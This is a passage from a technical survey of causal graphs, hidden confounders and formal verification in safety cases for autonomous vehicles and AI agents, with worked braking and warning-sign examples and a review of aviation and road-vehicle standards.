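None of these works passes its confounding bounds to a model checker or a neural network verifier, although doing so looks straightforward for small models. The intervals in an interval MDP usually represent sampling error, but a checker accepts intervals from any source. For a memoryless confounder, engineers could enter the interval from 0.28% to 2.72% for coasting, and worst-case value iteration would return the 24.1% over ten encounters. They would have to widen the interval further to allow for sampling error as well. Lally and colleagues handle a hidden confounder but assume exact probabilities for the recorded variables, while the same group's work on interval MDPs handles estimated probabilities but no confounder.

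*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* is the closest work from control engineering. Its method permits an action only if the action does not lower the expected probability of staying safe for the rest of the run, and the paper proves that such an action always exists. The method computes this probability from confounded logs using a recorded mediator, a variable through which the action has its entire effect. The hidden variable must not influence the mediator except through the action. If these conditions hold, the data determine the effect exactly and no Λ is needed.

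In a simulated test, human drivers braked harder on slippery roads, but the logs did not record slipperiness. The car had to obey a varying speed limit for ten steps with probability at least 80%. It met this requirement with the new certificate but not with a standard barrier function based on the logged statistics. However, the simulation supplied the new method with correct safety probabilities, so it did not test whether engineers could obtain them from logs. The obvious mediator, the car's actual deceleration, would not qualify because slipperiness affects it directly.

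In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use passive logs in a worst-case safety calculation. They build a shield for software agents that use tools such as file commands, and bound the risk for every controller the shield might restrain. Seven controllers tested with the shield produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The method normally assumes that the recorded state has the Markov property. Engineers can relax this assumption by declaring a tolerance η for how much the next-state probabilities may vary with earlier history, which raises the risk bound by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.01 and ten steps, the increase could be as much as 5 percentage points, which is the braking car's entire limit. The tolerance covers only the agent's own history, so a hidden circumstance that influenced both the logged action and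 its result could still invalidate the bound.

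## Evidence for the causal graph and its place in a safety case

Nearly every guarantee so far depends on a causal graph, and the bounds that allow for hidden confounders also depend on a limit that someone has to justify. Evidence for either can come from engineering knowledge, algorithms that infer arrows from data, or experiments.

Engineering knowledge is strongest for mechanisms that people built. Brake pressure causes deceleration, not the reverse, and an event cannot cause an earlier one. Source code can even justify leaving an arrow out of the graph. If a controller receives only the speed and the gap, anything else on the road can influence its action only through those two inputs. Human drivers have no source code, but engineers can ask them why they brake, and they may mention the queue, which is missing from the 100,000 log entries.

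Discovery algorithms infer the causal graph from data. One common type tests which variables are independent of each other, with or without holding others fixed. It then looks for the graphs that imply exactly those independences, and usually there are several.

### Three graphs, one set of data

In a made-up example, a road has an electronic warning sign, and a log records for each ten-minute period whether the sign was lit, whether traffic was slow and whether there was a collision. The log does not record the order of events within a period. Traffic is slow in 20% of periods. The sign is lit in 90% of the slow periods and 10% of the others. There is a collision in 2% of the slow periods and 0.1% of the others, whether or not the sign is lit.

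The sign and collisions are therefore related overall (collisions occur in 1.42% of periods with the sign lit and 0.15% of the rest) but independent once the traffic speed is known. Three graphs imply this pattern, and each can reproduce the data exactly:

| Graph | Meaning | Collision rate if the sign is always off |
|---|---|---|
| Sign → speed → collision | The sign slows traffic, and slow traffic leads to collisions | 0.15% |
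| Sign ← speed → collision | Slow traffic switches on the sign and leads to collisions | 0.48% |
| Sign ← speed ← collision | Collisions slow traffic, and slow traffic switches on the sign | 0.48% |

The overall collision rate is 0.48%. Switching off the sign would prevent two thirds of collisions if the first graph is correct, but none if either of the other two is. The data do rule out a fourth graph, sign → speed ← collision, because it implies that the sign and collisions are unrelated overall.

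The three graphs in the table form one equivalence class. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes. The six graphs in the largest class connect every pair of variables and imply no independence, so they fit any data. The braking graph with the queue recorded belongs to this class.

More variables or accurate timestamps can narrow the choice. Here, a log that showed whether the sign came on before or after traffic slowed would probably settle the first arrow. An intervention on the speed would settle both. Suppose the police slow the traffic with an escort vehicle in randomly chosen periods:

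| True graph | Does the sign respond? | Do collisions respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign → speed → collision | No | Yes |
| Sign ← speed → collision | Yes | Yes |
| Sign ← speed ← collision | Yes | No |

Choosing the periods at random removes every arrow into the speed, including arrows from hidden causes. If the police chose the periods themselves, they might choose dangerous ones.

### Faithfulness

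An algorithm has to assume faithfulness to draw conclusions from an independence. Faithfulness means that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph requires it. Zhang and colleagues, who give a machine-checked proof explaining d-separation through the equations of an SCM, note that variables can be independent by accident when the effects along different paths cancel.

In the driving logs, early braking appears almost unrelated to collisions. Drivers who coasted collided in 0.37% of cases and drivers who braked early in 0.38%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.04 percentage points, more than four times the difference, so a statistical test will find no relationship between braking and collisions. Yet forcing a car to brake early instead of coasting cuts its collision rate by a factor of more than eleven. This effect doesn't show in the logs because drivers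 brake where the danger is greatest.

Recording the queue would not necessarily help. The PC algorithm, a classic causal discovery method, starts with lines between all pairs of variables and erases a line as soon as it finds an independence between the two variables. It would first erase the line between braking and collisions. Because the queue is related to both, and they were independent without holding the queue fixed, the algorithm would then output the graph A → Q ← C, in which braking (A) and collisions (C) both cause queues (Q). A difference of 0.01 percentage points would need about 8.5 million encounters to reach the usual 5% significance level.

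Such cancellations are common in controlled systems because controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. A good cruise control opens the throttle on a hill just enough to hold the speed constant. In its logs, the speed is unrelated to both the slope and the throttle, although both affect it strongly. A discovery algorithm applied to these logs might leave out the arrows from slope and throttle to speed, which matter most for safety.

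### Testing for hidden confounders

No analysis of actions and collisions alone can rule out a hidden confounder. The real drivers react to queues, but their logs would look the same if they ignored the road, coasted at random 74% of the time, and collided in 0.37% of the cases where they coasted and 0.38% of those where they braked.

Engineers can sometimes detect the confounder by checking another variable that the action cannot affect, such as the traffic speed on the same stretch five minutes earlier. Suppose traffic was already slow then in 80% of encounters with a queue and 5% of those without. It would have been slow before 57% of the cases of early braking but only 7% of the cases of coasting. Braking cannot change earlier traffic, so the drivers must have reacted to that traffic or to something connected with it. This is a good reason to reject a graph in which nothing influences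 the action. Finding no relation would be only weak evidence for such a graph, because a hidden confounder might be unrelated to earlier traffic.

Engineers can test the graph directly by forcing the car to coast regardless of the road. If the graph without the queue is correct, the collision rate should equal the logged rate of 0.37%, or about one collision in 300 encounters. There will actually be about six. If the engineers reject the graph at four or more collisions, they have about an 87% chance of detecting the error, but the experiment will cause several crashes.

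A safer experiment would have the car always brake early. The same graph predicts a collision rate of 0.38% for this action, but the true rate is 0.18%. Over 5,000 encounters, the graph predicts about 19 collisions, while the true rate would produce about 9. Rejecting the graph if there are 11 or fewer collisions would reveal the error with a probability of about 80%, and the cars in the experiment would have half as many collisions as the human drivers. However, the experiment would not measure the collision rate for coasting, only show that the logs should not be used to estimate it.

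### Tests that can refute a graph

Zhang and colleagues derive two experiments of this kind from their theorem. The first applies when the graph d-separates two variables without conditioning on any others. The experimenter changes one of the two by intervening only on it and its causes. If the other variable also changes, the graph is wrong.

The second experiment applies when the graph separates two variables only if a third is held fixed. Their example is a graph in which caffeine has no effect on a student's grades, except possibly through the courseload. The experimenter increases the student's caffeine intake and, if the courseload changes as a result, restores it by making the student drop the extra classes. If the grades still change, the graph is wrong. Similarly, engineers who believed in sign → speed → collision could switch on the warning sign and use the escort vehicle to hold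 traffic at its previous speed. A change in the collision rate would reveal a missing arrow from the sign to collisions, for example because drivers look at the sign instead of the road.

The proofs compare a system before and after a change, holding all random factors fixed except those the experimenter deliberately altered. On a road, these factors differ at every encounter, so a single collision does not refute anything and engineers have to compare rates. They also have to be sure that the intervention changed only what they intended, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave outside their framework.

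Passing these tests does not prove that the graph is correct either. A wrong graph can pass if the real mechanisms happen to hide the effect, as when two effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues can prove only that a graph separates the two variables if no system with that graph could ever fail the test, and engineers have just one system to test.

### How many interventions find the arrows

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, calculate how quickly interventions reduce the chance of missing an arrow. They study language-model agents that work with several connected software modules, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. Their method keeps an arrow between two modules if, in at least one trial, an action in the first leads to a matching response in the second. Let q be the smallest probability that a trial carries out the intended intervention,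 and r the smallest probability that the response is then detected. With E true arrows and at least N independent trials for each,

P(at least one true arrow is missing) ≤ E · e^(−Nqr)

For 20 arrows and qr = 0.5, twelve trials per arrow bring this probability below 5%. If the response appears in only 1% of trials, each arrow needs about 600 trials. An arrow that matters only in rare cases may need more trials than is practical. In the earlier example, spray disables both queue sensors together about once in 91,000 queues, so finding that one arrow with 95% confidence would take about 270,000 queues.

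The theorem does not limit the number of superfluous arrows. One matching response is enough to add an arrow, so if an unrelated module happens to produce a match in 1% of trials, the probability of a superfluous arrow after 300 trials is 95%. Song and Cai reduce the problem by also checking that the direction and delay of responses are consistent, but the theorem does not cover those checks. Superfluous arrows are safer than missing ones because they usually make a proof more cautious.

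In a synthetic test, more interventions raised the method's F1 score for recovered arrows from 0 to 0.889. F1 combines the share of true arrows found with the share of drawn arrows that are true. A graph with 80% of the true arrows and no false ones would score 0.889. On 140 recorded runs of software agents, the method scored a perfect 1, compared with 0.308 for a simpler method that used the raw records. A third of the simpler method's arrows were false, so its F1 score implies that it found only a fifth of the true ones.

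These figures are probably optimistic for driving. A software agent can repeat an action many times quickly and with little risk, whereas each trial on a road takes time and may injure someone. Drivers also react to one another within fractions of a second, and to intentions that no sensor records. Even in software, the method treats the agent's ordinary actions as interventions, which is correct only if no hidden factor influenced the choice of action.

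An agent's success rate is weak evidence that its causal graph is right, so assessors cannot substitute good performance for such tests. In Song and Cai's household tasks, agents succeeded 42.5% of the time when given the true causal graph and 41.8% with no world model. The full method, which had to recover its graph, reached 49.6%. Song and Cai attribute the difference to how well agents use the information.

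### What a number of safe trials can support

Engineers can also bypass the graph and test the finished policy. If the policy fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a collision support an upper limit of 1% on the probability of collision per encounter. Song and Cai's bound uses the same arithmetic. It requires about 3/r trials for a single arrow whose effect always follows the intended intervention but is detected with probability r.

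A policy that is safe enough may still fail a test that allows no collisions. Always braking early, at 0.18%, has a 42% chance of at least one collision in 300 encounters. Engineers can allow a collision or two if they fix the rule in advance and run more trials:

| Collisions allowed | Trials needed to support 1% | Always braking early passes | Always coasting passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 58% | 0.2% |
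| 1 | 473 | 79% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 628 | 89% | 0.02% |

These trials need no causal graph, so a missing arrow cannot affect their results. But they must be independent and resemble the encounters the car will meet in service. If the engineers test only on clear roads, a policy that always coasts gets through 300 encounters without a collision 74% of the time. If queues persist and all 300 encounters take place on one day, the figure is 59%, because four days in five have no queues. When a requirement covers a whole run, each run counts as one trial, so testing a limit of 5% over ten encounters takes about 60 runs, or 600 encounters.

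Trials alone cannot show that a policy's failure rate is very low. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, and any change to the policy restarts the count. A proof can support such a claim, but only if its assumptions hold. A few hundred trials may therefore be most useful for testing those assumptions, as in the experiment with forced early braking.

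### When experiments are too dangerous

Engineers cannot make cars coast toward real queues, but they can use a padded dummy vehicle on a test track to measure the 10% collision rate for coasting toward a queue. They would first have to identify queues as a factor, and they would still need traffic counts to learn that queues occur in 20% of encounters.

Simulators are cheaper still, and they can replace experiments on mechanisms that engineers already understand, such as how far a car slides on a wet road. But they cannot replace experiments that test the causal graph, because a simulator is itself a causal model, and an intervention in it reveals only the arrows that its developers programmed or a network learned.

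Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, illustrates the difference with visibility. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions, but engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. In a simulator, they can thicken the fog and change nothing else. The answer will be right only if the simulated drivers slow down in fog as real ones do.

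A simulator can also help engineers decide which real experiments are worth running. They can run the policy with each doubtful arrow present, absent or reversed, and see which changes affect the verdict. In the earlier example with the speed reading, reversing one arrow changed the verdict on coasting, so they would first check when the car took its reading. Experiments on an arrow can wait if the verdict is the same in every variant.

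### The graph as a named assumption

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "at most 1% of encounters end in a collision", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A formal proof can support the step from the model to the claim. The model then needs evidence of its own. If the graph appears only as an input file for the verifier, an assessor may never ask about it. A better safety case lists each causal assumption separately, with the evidence for it, a person who is responsible for it, and a monitor that can show it to be wrong. For the car that brakes early only for queues, part of the list might be:

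| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from queues, nothing hidden influences both braking and collisions in the logs | Driver interviews, trial with randomly assigned early braking | Data team | Collisions and near misses, counted separately for each action |
| At most 20% of encounters involve a queue | Traffic counts on the approved routes | Operations team | Queue detections per route |
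| The sensor misses at most 5% of queues, in fog as well as clear weather | Track tests at several levels of visibility | Perception team | Comparison with traffic reports |
| On a clear road, both actions are equally safe | Randomised trial on clear roads | Vehicle safety team | Collisions on clear roads, by action |

The owner matters because evidence goes out of date. A new junction may create queues where there were none, and someone needs the authority to withdraw the car from that road until the engineers have repeated the proof.

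*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes a similar check during operation. Because better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent, a separate component should check whether current evidence supports the premises of a safety mechanism. If it does not, the system revises its model, gathers more information, hands over the decision or declines to act. This works for premises that someone has written down. No written premise would cover a missing queue, so the only warning would come from a broad monitor such as the collision count.

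### Structural Causal World Models

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and co-authors, 2026), from researchers at the University of York, proposes a causal model designed for safety cases. The model formally describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including the environment, the context and the system's own state. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that both people and programs can check.

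Engineers are meant to use the same model to trace how a hazard arises, derive safety requirements for individual components, verify probabilistic guarantees and build run-time monitors. This addresses a practical problem Zou describes, which is that the perception system, planner, simulator, monitors and safety case may each define uncertainty or the limits of safe operation differently. In the braking car, for example, the simulator might treat fog as a cause of missed queues while the verifier treats misses as random. Both could be internally consistent, but the proof would not apply to the car in the simulator.

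Sharing one graph also carries a risk, because any cause it omits will be missing from the requirements, the proof and the monitors, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The driving examples in the York proposal show how to use a graph for hazard analysis and requirements, but they are not evidence that a graph is correct. The safety case still needs that evidence from the interviews, trials and counts described above, preferably from people who did not draw the graph.

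### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation already accepts formal proof for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis but requires them to describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. That rule could extend naturally to a causal graph, but DO-333 was written for programs with explicit requirements, not learned components.

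The rules for learned components are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning and hybrid systems will follow later. The first version would therefore not cover a causal control policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, although a draft of EASA's separate concept paper on AI does include reinforcement learning.

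In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system containing AI does its job safely and dependably under the operating conditions its developer has declared. The evidence includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring, and controls on the quality and representativeness of data. It does not include formal proof or causal assumptions. Representative data also do not prevent confounding, since the driving logs are confounded even though they represent human driving perfectly.

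The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, but it is late. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what more reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027. None of the group's eight listed documents is about formal methods or causal models.

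ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems, recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest integrity levels. The missing queue falls under a different standard, ISO 21448 (2022), because every component of the car works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system without faults meets a situation its design does not handle. It requires engineers to look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risk from scenarios that nobody has yet identified. A triggering condition is a causal idea, and a queue that the car cannot detect would be a good example. But the standard does not require engineers to draw a causal graph or to check whether their driving data are confounded.

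ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI in road vehicles and calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the AI components are safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. According to *Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, it prescribes no integrity levels, and the developer must show that the chosen approach is adequate for the risk. It also addresses "unknown unknowns". A developer could submit a formal proof as evidence under either document and list the causal graph among the proof's assumptions. Neither document requires the graph, so whether anyone examines it depends on the developer and the assessor.
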